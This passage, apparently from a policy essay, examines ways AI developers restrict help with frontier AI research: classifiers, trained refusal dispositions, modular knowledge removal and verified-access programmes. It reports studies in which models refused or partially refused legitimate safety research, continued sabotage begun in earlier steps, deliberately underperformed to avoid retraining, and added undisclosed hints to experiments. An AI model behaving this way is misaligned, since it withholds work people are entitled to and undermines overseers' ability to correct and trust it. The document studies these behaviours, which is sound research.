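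Anthropic still gives this restriction less prominence than its others. Like the launch post in June, Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but doesn't mention frontier model development. It offers verification programmes for professionals in those two fields, but none for AI researchers. The page also advertises the model for machine-learning research, including running repeated experiments to raise a system's scores and running ablations, which remove one part of a system to see what it contributed.

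Much capabilities research consists of exactly this kind of work. Anthropic is therefore not trying to separate alignment research from capabilities research in general. It sells help with both, and withholds its best models' help with a few subjects close to the hardware and the largest training runs. (Whether the model itself declines some safety research is a separate matter, which Anthropic tests apart from the classifiers.)

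### Other developers

Contracts that forbid customers from building rival models are common. Anthropic told Fortune that its ban is standard across the industry (Quiroz-Gutierrez).

Downgrades without a full explanation also occur outside AI research. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, on OpenAI's community forum, a customer complained that requests to a premium model had gone to a smaller one since the premium model's release. A reply on behalf of OpenAI's team said that "account activity" can temporarily limit access to certain models, even for paying subscribers, and that the company could give no further details about the checks. The exchange does not connect these limits with AI research, but like Fable 5's first users, a customer in this position may notice that the answers have become worse and cannot find out what they did to cause it.

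## Trained dispositions: models that choose which research to help

A developer can also train a model to help with some research and decline the rest, without using a separate program to sort requests. Anthropic instead enforces Fable 5's restriction with classifiers. Most published tests of dispositions measure whether models refuse safety research that their developers want them to do, not whether they help selectively. In 2025, some models often refused such research.

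### From a written principle to a habit

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a public document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. Anthropic writes that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". A developer that wanted a selective model could add a passage to such a document on which AI research to help with, which to decline, and why.

The passage affects the model only through training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study by fellows of two research training programmes, shows how such training can work. The fellows trained "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request and which researchers use to test for dangerous capabilities, but a developer could use the same steps to teach a model to decline.

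The fellows first wrote a constitution for the helpful-only character. They then trained models to imitate conversations in which the model either answered harmful requests or discussed the constitution. In one version, they also trained on synthetic documents based on the constitution, so the model picked up the character by predicting text about it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a judge model scored each answer by how well it followed the constitution.

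For this last step they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same request. In its simplest form, training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = score − average score of the group

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a request for a pretraining pipeline, and the judge scores each answer 1 if the model declines and 0 if it helps. If the model declines in two of them, the average score is 0.25. An answer's advantage is its score minus this average, which is 0.75 for declining and −0.25 for helping, so training makes the model more likely to decline. If the model helps in all eight, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing. One reason to train on examples first is to make the model decline often enough that reinforcement learning has something to reward.

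Training with a judge also risks teaching the model to please the judge. Anthropic found mild signs of this in a version of Mythos 5. In some coding tasks, the model's internal activity represented that its work would be graded. When researchers suppressed that activity, the model less often announced that it was following instructions or flagged minor decisions as judgement calls. The activity was also weaker in ordinary use than in training. The affected habits were superficial, but a habit of declining certain research could also fade outside training if it depended on the same activity.

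### What a model can take into account

If a user asks for a distributed training loop, the model can look for the purpose in the run size listed in the settings file, the project notes, and the user's earlier description of a study of filtered training data. If the purpose is still unclear, it can ask. It can also do part of the work and explain what it left out. For example, it might write a loop for eight chips but decline to tune it for ten thousand.

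Anthropic's classifiers also read files and earlier messages, so the model's advantage over them comes more from being able to reason for longer and ask people questions than from seeing more context.

Users can lie in reply, however, just as they can to get around a purpose rule. Dispositions are also harder to adjust than classifiers. A developer can move a classifier's threshold, with a known effect on its error rates, without changing the model. To change a disposition, the developer has to retrain the model and check that nothing else has changed.

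### Refusals in a simulated laboratory

The most detailed evidence on how models choose between kinds of research comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 Preview (a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5), and OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the models would sabotage safety research, and noticed refusals while testing for this.

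Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with tools copied from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A second model wrote the user's messages and made up the results of commands. If the model under test refused or seemed to suspect a test, the second model could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

Souly and colleagues built each scenario from four parts: the goal of the research, the method, whether the research would change the model under test or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. The safety goals included reducing self-preservation, changing a model's values, and making models less likely to report wrongdoing when there was none. The general goals included improving a model's mathematics, writing better tests and fixing errors in its use of tools. Both kinds of scenario used much the same methods, such as generating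 training data or summarising the results of training runs.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview refused tasks with safety goals far more often than tasks with general goals. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Overall, refusal rates did not depend on whether the research would change the model being tested.

Withholding aims for the opposite result. These two models helped more readily with improving a model's mathematics, which is capabilities research, than with reducing its self-preservation, which is alignment research.

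The gap probably overstates the problem for ordinary safety research. Souly and colleagues chose safety goals that would provoke unusual behaviour, based on how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5 Preview had behaved. This also biases the comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, because they did not choose goals to provoke those models. The general tasks had a flaw that would narrow the gap. The second model had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made a harmless task sound worse, for example by turning a goal of better mathematics into one of solving pupils' homework for them. Removing those instructions lowered refusals of general tasks by Sonnet 4.5 but slightly raised them for Opus 4.5 Preview.

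Letting the models reason before answering made little difference to Sonnet 4.5 and slightly reduced refusals by Opus 4.5 Preview. In its reasoning, Opus 4.5 Preview sometimes considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking the wider implications. Some of its refusals therefore look more like a first reaction than a settled judgement.

The models gave several reasons for refusing. Some objected to the goal, arguing for instance that self-preservation was sometimes valid or that models should be able to report wrongdoing. Some objected to taking part in their own training without human approval. Others objected that the change was too broad because it would directly affect models in public use, and offered recommendations instead of doing the work.

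The worries about approval and breadth could apply to any research on a production model. The objection to the goal applies mostly to alignment research, because that research changes a model's values. A model trained to hold certain values has a reason to object to weakening them, but no comparable reason to object to making a model better at algebra. This would explain why the models refused to help with alignment research rather than capabilities research, without any developer intending it.

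The refusals were not very firm. When Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview worked alone, they often reported a task as finished without attempting it. They then received an automatic prompt to continue. After two or three such prompts, they sometimes decided the task was harmless after all and did it, although the prompts contained no new information about the task's purpose.

The institute's researchers also ran into two refusals in their own work. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 would not help format text describing the study's scenarios, and said it did not want to assist research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. In the second, a researcher wanted to automatically edit transcripts so that models being tested would report that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 objected that this would trick models about their situation and undermine evaluations. It complied after the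 researcher added a Q&A file to the project explaining why the research mattered, but Opus 4.5 Preview refused even with the file.

A classifier with a fixed boundary could not have considered the researcher's explanation this way. But Sonnet 4.5 could not verify the file, and an engineer at a rival company could write an equally persuasive one.

### Later models

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues ran a follow-up on Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to UK AISI's post of the same title, the follow-up had 297 scenarios, and the models worked through each task alone. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview refused almost none of the safety tasks. The institute names only these two as refusing so rarely, so Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 may have refused somewhat more. Neither study found a model sabotaging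 research unprompted, but most models in the follow-up sometimes continued sabotage already begun in simulated earlier steps.

All four models sometimes completed only part of a task. UK AISI measured this more closely in June, when it tested Mythos 5 for the Fable 5 system card. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 never fully refused to assist with safety research but partially refused in 7.2% of cases. Partial refusal rates for older models were 14.6% for Mythos Preview, 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7.

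A partial refusal that the user doesn't notice can mislead a researcher, just as silent degradation can. For example, a model might write training examples that discourage self-preservation but leave out the situations it finds most objectionable. If the model says what it left out, the researcher can write the missing examples.

Anthropic runs its own simpler test, which uses single messages asking for coding help with a clear safety application. Opus 4.6 refused 12% of these requests and Mythos Preview refused 18%, though most of Mythos Preview's refusals were partial. Mythos 5 had the lowest rate Anthropic had measured up to June 2026, so its rate was below 12% if the test had not changed. Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5 but less often than every older model.

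Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the small difference between them presumably comes from Fable 5's classifiers, or from the older model that takes over when they trigger. A difference this small is mildly reassuring about the classifiers' effect on safety research. But the result may not hold for a large pretraining study, because short requests that plainly concern safety are the easiest for a classifier to recognise.

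A low refusal rate on safety research also does not make a model selective. That depends on a difference:

selectivity = refusal rate on capabilities research − refusal rate on safety research

A model that refuses nothing has zero selectivity. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview had negative selectivity in the first UK study, at least on the tasks Souly and colleagues chose. Newer models refuse less safety research, which brings their selectivity closer to zero, but it becomes positive only if they also decline capabilities research. Testing a model for selectivity would require matched safety and capabilities requests.

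### What happens when users state a purpose

In principle, a model could decide which research to help with based on users' stated purposes. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more*, a short 2025 post, describes a case where this backfired. In the test, four models had to rewrite each of 100 harmful requests from a public dataset as a harmless request of similar length and technical level. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave partial or poor answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned before answering, did the task.

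The post attributes this result to the training that makes public models cautious. A more specific explanation is that people who want harmful answers often pose as researchers, so a model trained to resist them may treat the claim to be a researcher as a warning sign. The test covered a single task, with three runs, on models that developers have long since replaced. It shows that an honest label can make a model less helpful, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with current models.

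A larger experiment from November 2026 found a clear effect of purpose in a newer Claude model. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied whether models show concern for one another's welfare. As part of this, the researchers asked five models to build experiments that might be bad for the AI systems involved, if those systems have any welfare. One request was for a set of secretly impossible tasks that the user would give to a model many times to collect its most extreme displays of distress.

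The request came in three versions that differed by one sentence. The figures show how often each model refused the request, or removed the harmful part of the experiment and told the user.

| Model | No purpose stated | "Might inform some future research" | Not for research, just curious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 15% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 18% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% | 7% |
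| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1% | 1% | 10% |

Claude was about three times as likely to decline when the user said that the work was not for research. But mentioning research made little difference compared with giving no purpose, because Claude tended to assume that the user was a researcher. The disposition therefore mainly affects people who say that their work isn't research. An engineer who wants help with a rival model could do about as well by giving no purpose as by inventing a safety project.

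Claude also distinguished between similar experiments. It never declined the two that Cassel and colleagues judged most valuable for safety, which measured reward hacking under pressure and emotional instability. It always declined or altered requests to train a model to report that it was content or to deny noticing changes to its internal activity. It objected mainly that the training would make the model's reports about itself dishonest. A trained model can therefore draw fairly fine distinctions within AI research. But these distinctions concerned honesty and the treatment of the models in the experiments, which were both clear from the requests, whereas the effect of a training loop on AI progress is rarely clear from a request for one.

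The stated purpose also changed how Claude did work it had agreed to do. In the emotional instability experiment, the user wanted to know how a model behaves when its coding task is impossible. Claude added some protection for that model, such as a way to give up, in 51% of cases when the user gave no purpose, 59% when the user mentioned AI safety, and 98% when the user mentioned AI welfare.

Some of these additions could distort the results. Cassel and colleagues looked at 160 of Claude's versions and found that 56% hinted to the model that its task might be impossible. Claude told the user about the hint in only one of them. They think this was an oversight and not sabotage, partly because Claude nearly always disclosed the exit itself. Still, even with a refusal rate of 0%, a researcher might measure a model's reaction to hopeless tasks without realising that the model had received a hint.

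Claude also expressed more concern about experiments on larger models. Cassel and colleagues named 66 different open models as the subject of an experiment and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between the number of parameters and Claude's expressions of concern. The model's name was Claude's only information about its size. A disposition can therefore respond to scale without an explicit threshold, which might be useful to a developer trying to restrict large training runs. But here it made Claude most hesitant about experiments on the largest models, where safety researchers most need to check whether findings from small models hold.

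### Whether reluctance would spread to safety work

Training a model to be reluctant to help with capabilities research might also make it refuse safety research. Testing this would require training that reluctance into a model and measuring its refusals of safety research before and after. The closest evidence here comes from the helpful-only study, which instead trained refusals away.

In the simplest version of that training, the fellows rewarded Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models for complying with harmful requests, and added math problems to preserve their general ability. The Qwen models also became less likely to refuse questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, even in Chinese, although the training was entirely in English and included nothing about censorship. The Haiku model's responses often expressed a wish for greater capabilities. Training on the same amount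 of harmless data had no such effects, so the content of the examples caused them.

The spread was also uneven. An existing helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and sometimes expressed regret after complying with one. A developer that trains reluctance into a model should therefore expect it to decline some research it should help with and to help with some it should decline.

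A simple model shows where the first kind of error comes from. Suppose the chance that an AI model declines a request is

P(decline) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = −4 + t + r

The term t applies only if the request involves large-scale training code, and r only if the user plainly wants to build a rival to the developer's models. Before training, both are zero and the model declines about 2% of requests. The developer then trains it on requests that have both features until it declines 88% of them, which requires t + r = 6.

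Different splits of the 6 between t and r fit the training examples equally well. Only t affects how often the model declines requests from a safety researcher who needs large-scale training code. The model declines 2% of this researcher's requests if t is 0, 27% if t is 3, and 88% if t is 6.

The obvious remedy is to add requests from safety researchers that involve nearly the same code, and reward the model for helping with them. This lowers t and raises r. But the model can then recognise a rival only by signs of the rival's purpose, so a rival who hides those signs gets help too. The model has the same limit as a classifier, except that it can ask questions.

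Written principles seem to make it easier to control how trained behaviour spreads. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, models also trained on the constitution were less misaligned, had a more consistent character and better followed instructions to refuse harmful requests. But the researchers had to specify such behaviours individually, because general training in helpfulness did not produce them. A developer would likewise have to cover many particular cases of safety research, such as large pretraining studies and tests of dangerous capabilities.

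As a worrying side effect, the models trained on synthetic documents deliberately did worse at arithmetic more often than the others when they learned that a high score could lead to retraining, especially if they had been given a goal that the retraining would threaten. A model trained on such documents to hold back on capabilities research might quietly give worse help, which is the behaviour that Anthropic had to abandon in Fable 5's safeguards.

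The reason behind a principle can also make refusals spread to other research. If the constitution's reason for declining capabilities research is that faster AI progress is dangerous, a model that reasons well may apply that reason to alignment research, much of which also speeds up progress. It might accept Nielsen's argument about RLHF and decline to help with alignment techniques that make powerful systems easier to sell. A bare list of forbidden topics would avoid this, but then the model would do little that a topic classifier could not.

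Refusals fell between the two UK studies, which is the best evidence that developers can contain the problem. Whatever Anthropic changed, newer models stopped refusing most of the safety tasks, and Opus 4.8 could still decline experiments that it judged harmful. But nobody was also trying to make those models reluctant to help with pretraining or training infrastructure. If developers did, some of that reluctance seems likely to spread to safety work. The effect would probably be worst for large training studies, where the code is nearly identical to capabilities code.

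### The developer's own research

A disposition also affects the company that trained it. Anthropic can run Claude without Fable 5's classifiers for its own staff, but a tendency in the model's parameters is present wherever the model runs. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so a Claude that declined capabilities research would hinder the company's main business. Anthropic would need a second version without the disposition, or an instruction that reliably switched it off.

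Anyone outside the company who wanted the same help would try to exploit such an instruction. A second version of the model has other problems. For example, the helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed more often than the ordinary version in a test where a high score conflicted with its assigned goal.

A more basic objection to letting a model choose which research to help is that it might refuse to train later models towards the goals people have set. Cassel and colleagues warn that such refusals could be catastrophic if people had come to depend on models to align later ones. They also warn that a model that never objects would build a harmful training pipeline for anyone who asked. A developer could make refusals less dangerous by training the model to decline openly and defer to the company's authorised staff. Outside researchers would not have that authority, so what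 help they get would still depend on the model's judgement.

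## Removing knowledge from a model and restoring it for verified researchers

A model trained to refuse a request may still contain the knowledge needed to fulfil it, so someone could get the help by rewording the request or retraining the model. A developer could instead try to build a model that lacks the knowledge, and give a version that has it to researchers whose identity and work the developer has checked.

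### Models that will not help and models that cannot

*Position* (2026) argues that developers should treat control over capabilities as a separate goal from alignment. It sorts controls by whether developers apply them to the training data, to the model's weights (its parameters), or as guardrails around the finished system. Classifiers are guardrails, so the model behind them keeps the abilities they block. Training a disposition changes the weights, but mainly affects how the model tends to use its knowledge.

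The practical test of whether an ability has been removed is how much retraining it takes to restore it. If a few examples are enough, the ability was only suppressed. It was removed if restoring it takes about as much data as teaching the subject to a model that never learned it, though many cases fall between the two.

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to filter it out of the training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the remaining data. On a test of harmful capabilities, the models' margin over random guessing fell by 33%, and they kept their useful abilities. On a four-choice test where guessing scores 25%, for example, a fall of that size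 would take a model from 40% to 35%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data of open-weight models to make them resist tampering. But filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer that also wants a version with the removed knowledge has to pay for a second pretraining run.

Unlearning takes less compute because it starts from a finished model. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every possible next word equal probability in text on the unwanted subject, while still predicting other text well. But such methods tend to hide knowledge without erasing it.

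Modular pretraining puts knowledge of each sensitive subject in its own part of the model, which the developer can switch off later. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a version called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). AE Studio, a technology company, did the work with Anthropic.

### How knowledge ends up in a module

Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block of neurons that processes one token at a time. Roland and colleagues kept this block as the "core" and added a much smaller one beside it for each restricted subject. With four subjects, the output of the layer is

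output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x)

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

The training text is labeled by subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module predict the next token together. Training always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most virology-specific knowledge builds up in the module. When the model trains on general text, the core learns as usual, and one time in five a randomly chosen module is also on. This trains the core to work whichever modules are on.

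To measure what a model had lost, Roland and colleagues compared it with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training the baseline needed to reach the same error ÷ the baseline's full training

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the fully trained baseline, and 0.5 means it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

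### What the experiments found

The first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. The last column of the table below gives the ratio on removed topics after an attacker retrained the model on a small sample of stories about those topics.

| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
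|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| One model with modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning with MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The modules had almost the same effect as filtering, while retraining undid nearly all of the unlearning. But even a filtered model reached 0.78 on topics excluded from its training data, because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens can also be learned from other stories.

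The second, more realistic experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to the baseline. This time the attacker had about half a million tokens on each removed subject, or 1.3% of the original text on that subject, and could train on them up to 200 times. Filtering and modules both resisted the attack well, but MaxEnt again did not.

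Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In one run at 200 million parameters, GRAM scored 0.99 on general text, 1.11 on subjects it kept and 0.69 on subjects it removed. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on removed subjects and recovered less when retrained, which is encouraging. But the baseline also improved with size, and Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

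Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM produced all five in one run. Modules can be combined, so four of them give 16 (2⁴) possible versions. A rival approach trains a filtered model and then adds a small removable adapter for each subject. It did about as well in the main tests but got worse when several adapters were on together.

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when half the training text had no labels. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general, so the model still learned the restricted subjects and scored 0.85 on them, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. This is probably because once a module has begun to specialise in a subject, similar unlabelled text mostly trains that module.

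These results don't show how the method would perform in a product. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and did not give them tasks. They also don't know whether the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would preserve the separation. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

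### Whether this could work for AI research

None of these experiments tried to remove knowledge of AI research. The closest is the Lisp module, because Roland and colleagues chose Lisp to stand in for a niche or proprietary codebase. But a simple program can pick out Lisp files, and most other code doesn't depend on them. Training code, by contrast, is largely ordinary Python. The calculus behind optimisation is also in physics textbooks, and weather services split calculations across many machines as AI companies do. A developer would have to decide how much of this counts as AI research, and whatever it left in the core would help the model work out the rest.

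Removal would also directly hinder safety studies. A researcher who wants to pretrain a small model on filtered text needs help with learning rates, batch sizes and the layout of the network. If that knowledge is in a module that is switched off, the model can't help, however well the researcher explains the purpose. Roland and colleagues accept that when restricted and wanted abilities overlap heavily, there may be no method that separates them cleanly.

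The experiments with the children's stories show this trade-off on a small scale. When the core never learned from stories on the restricted topics, the model scored 0.69 on those topics with the modules for them turned off, and 0.90 on general topics. When the core always learned from those stories, the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.97 respectively. Stronger isolation reduced general ability somewhat, even with topics as easy to separate as aliens and deadlines. The loss would probably be larger for AI research, and the ability most at risk is programming, which customers pay for.

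Agents can also acquire knowledge they lack. An agent with web access can read published papers and documentation about distributed training, and the user's own project may contain a working example. The agent can also find a learning rate that works by running the code at several and comparing the results, whereas it would need a laboratory to rediscover virology. Removing knowledge about AI research might therefore slow such an agent down without stopping it.

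The retraining results are less reassuring here than for biology. Resistance to retraining matters mainly when a model's weights are public or stolen, because API customers can't access them. In that case, the users a developer most wants to restrict are companies that train frontier models. These companies have the computing power, the staff and plenty of their own training code, so retraining on half a million tokens is a very poor guide to what they could do. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability even from a filtered model.

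Users may also get no warning that a module is missing. In one of the story tests, a boy hears a whirring sound outside before dawn. The baseline model continued the story with a spaceship landing in the yard. The GRAM model, with its alien module off, wrote fluently about tiny robots working in the fields. If a safety researcher asked for training code from a model without the relevant module, they might get plausible code with something important missing, as they might have under Fable 5's original safeguards. The developer could prevent most of this confusion by telling users which modules are off.

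Removing knowledge of a narrow topic looks more promising than removing knowledge of AI research as a whole. Kernels for unusual chips, one of Anthropic's current examples of restricted work, depend on hardware details that appear in relatively few documents and have little use elsewhere. A developer could label those documents fairly easily, though an agent given the chip's manual could still learn some of their contents.

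Modules would also solve a problem that trained reluctance creates for the developer's own research. The developer could keep every module on for its staff and switch some off for the public, without training a second model. It could also keep every module on for outside researchers it trusted, if it had a way to decide who they were.

### Verified access in cybersecurity and biology

Today's verified access programmes lift safeguards rather than restore missing knowledge. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, as the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards.

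The most detailed rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which had three tiers as of December 2026.

| Tier | Examples of the work it allows | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
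| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the work, and organisations confirm that they have security controls such as multi-factor login. The controls for the Red Team tier include background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government.

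The Red Team tier also requires evidence of real security work. A small testing firm without better-known credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent client reference, test report or statement of work with the confidential parts removed. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems, but applicants need separate permission to serve clients. Anthropic normally requires data retention to check for misuse and can withdraw access at any time. Some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier.

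Anthropic can still reject an organisation that passes the identity check. It also considers whether the organisation's main business is defensive, whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them, and whom the work is ultimately for. It takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

The Life Sciences Verification Program is newer. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations for the time being. Participants get safeguards designed for professional research and development, so they can do the kind of biology that Fable 5.1 passes to an Opus model. All other safeguards stay in place. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that have service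 agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 lists no equivalent programme for AI researchers, such as a safety researcher whose pretraining study triggers the frontier-development classifier.

Such a programme could help, because it would supply information that a single request lacks. In the earlier example, a classifier caught 180 of 200 requests for frontier model development, and wrongly blocked 100 requests from safety researchers and about 100 from everyone else. Suppose verified researchers send 80% of the safety requests and are exempt from the classifier. Wrongful blocks on safety research fall from 100 to 20, and precision rises from 47% to 60%, without any improvement to the classifier.

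The gain depends on approving the right people. If verified accounts also send 20 of the 200 frontier-development requests, all 20 get through, and the classifier misses 18 of the other 180. The total that get through rises from 20 to 38. Unverified researchers, who are likely to be newcomers, still have one request in twenty blocked.

AI safety also has fewer credentials to check than cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show a certificate, a public credit for finding a vulnerability, and written permission from the system's owner. Alignment research has no comparable licence, and nobody can authorise a training loop to be used only for safety. Papers, grants and references are informative, but someone who knows the field has to judge them.

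### Four applicants

Suppose Anthropic applied similar rules to its restriction on frontier model development. The four imaginary applicants here all want Fable's full help with distributed training.

An independent researcher can easily prove who they are, but their identity is weak evidence of what they will do. They may have no employer to vouch for them, and their best work may be unpublished. The cybersecurity rules limit individuals to the lowest tier, which wouldn't suit this case. One person with a modest computing budget can't train a frontier model, so a mistaken approval would do little direct harm. The main danger is that they pass the model's help to a company that can. Limiting how much they can use the model would reduce that danger and hold back less safety research than turning them away.

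The university group is the easiest to approve. Anthropic already has a way to recognise such groups, because its discounted plan for scientists, introduced in August 2026, requires a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution, who can then add the rest of the lab. The group's past papers are also good evidence of its purpose. But verification can't control who benefits from the findings, because the group publishes its results and a rival developer can use a better training method without using the model. Anthropic could ask to review papers before publication, but safety research depends on outsiders checking it, and Anthropic would have a commercial interest in the decision.

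The safety team at a rival company is the easiest to identify, and its work may matter most, because it studies models that large numbers of people will use. But its employer is the kind of customer the restriction targets. Anthropic could limit access to the safety team, since the cybersecurity programme already lets organisations assign access to particular workspaces or roles. However, the capabilities team can add a training loop to its codebase the day after the safety team debugs it, without either team having lied.

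Whether to approve this team depends on which of Anthropic's reasons for the restriction matters most. A careful rival could be approved if the main concern is weak safeguards, but not if it is the terms of service. The team might not apply anyway, because normal data retention would give a competitor a record of its unpublished research. Storing the data on infrastructure the rival controls would help, but the rival would then be reviewing its own use of the model.

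The start-up is the hardest case. Its registration papers confirm that it exists, and its website describes its work as AI safety. It might sell tests for deception, or a fix for reward hacking that lets coding companies train stronger models, and its founders could sincerely call either one safety work. Requiring a year in business and a client reference would exclude some impostors but also many honest new companies, and the reference might come from a frontier developer.

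It would be better to ask whom the start-up's work is ultimately for, as Anthropic already does with security firms. If most of the start-up's income comes from companies that use its methods to train larger models, approving it indirectly helps those companies. The answer can also change after approval, if the start-up finds a new customer or a frontier developer buys it. Anthropic would have to keep checking what the start-up does with the model, so it would still face much of the problem of judging purpose that verification was supposed to avoid.

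## How outsiders could audit the line

Most public information about how well these restrictions work comes from the companies that apply them. For example, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. A model might block fewer requests because its classifier is more accurate, because the developer now restricts less, or because more restricted requests get through. To tell which, an outsider would have to run the old and new versions on the same requests.

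### What an audit has to establish

An audit of a restriction on AI research should establish four things:

- whether the published restriction is the one the developer actually applies
- how often it blocks or weakens safety research
- how often the work it targets gets through
- whether the developer's commercial interest has moved the line

The published restriction is often too vague to check. Anthropic's list of examples is not exhaustive, so no blocked request could contradict it. When Anthropic dropped pretraining pipelines from the list, it may have narrowed the classifier or only shortened the list. An auditor who could read the written rules behind the classifier's training data could test the classifier against them.

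### A labelled set of tasks

The most direct test is to collect several hundred research tasks, have independent experts label them, send each one to the model and count the blocks. If the safeguard is visible, an ordinary paid account is technically enough, because Anthropic's API returns the category of each block. The auditor would still want the developer's agreement, since hundreds of requests close to the line look like an attempt to probe the safeguard.

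The tasks should resemble real work. Souly and colleagues did this well in their study of refusals. They logged their own institute's use of Claude Code, had a language model summarise each session as a task, and ran those tasks in their simulated laboratory. When they showed models a real session beside a simulated one, the best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An auditor could ask safety researchers for records of past projects and turn them into tasks in the same way.

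Experts will disagree about some of the labels, as they still do about RLHF. Suppose they agree that 240 tasks are safety research and are split over another 60. The classifier blocks 30 of the disputed tasks and nothing else. The false positive rate is then 10% (30 of 300) if all the disputed tasks count as safety research, and zero if none do. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is in the labels. The auditor would do better to publish both figures and describe the disputed tasks in general terms than to drop those tasks, since they are the closest to the line, where wrongful blocks are most likely.

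It also helps to ask the experts separately whether the task falls within the published restriction and whether it is safety research. For a large pretraining study, both answers may be yes. Blocking it would then follow the developer's stated policy but still hold back safety research. Experts should find the first question easier, because it depends mainly on the subject of the request.

If an auditor submits 300 independent safety tasks and none are blocked, the true false positive rate is probably below about 1%. At a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no blocks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Even at a rate of 1%, a researcher who sends 50 requests in a day has a 39% chance of at least one block. To show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 tasks without a block. The tasks also have to be different from one another, because 300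 variations on ten projects provide little more evidence than the ten projects alone.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how often the classifier misses restricted tasks. If it blocks 90 of 100, its true miss rate is probably between about 6% and 17%. But this estimate only covers people who ask plainly. To find out what a determined rival could get, the auditor would also need skilled testers who reword requests, hide the topic and split a project into small pieces.

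### Paired requests

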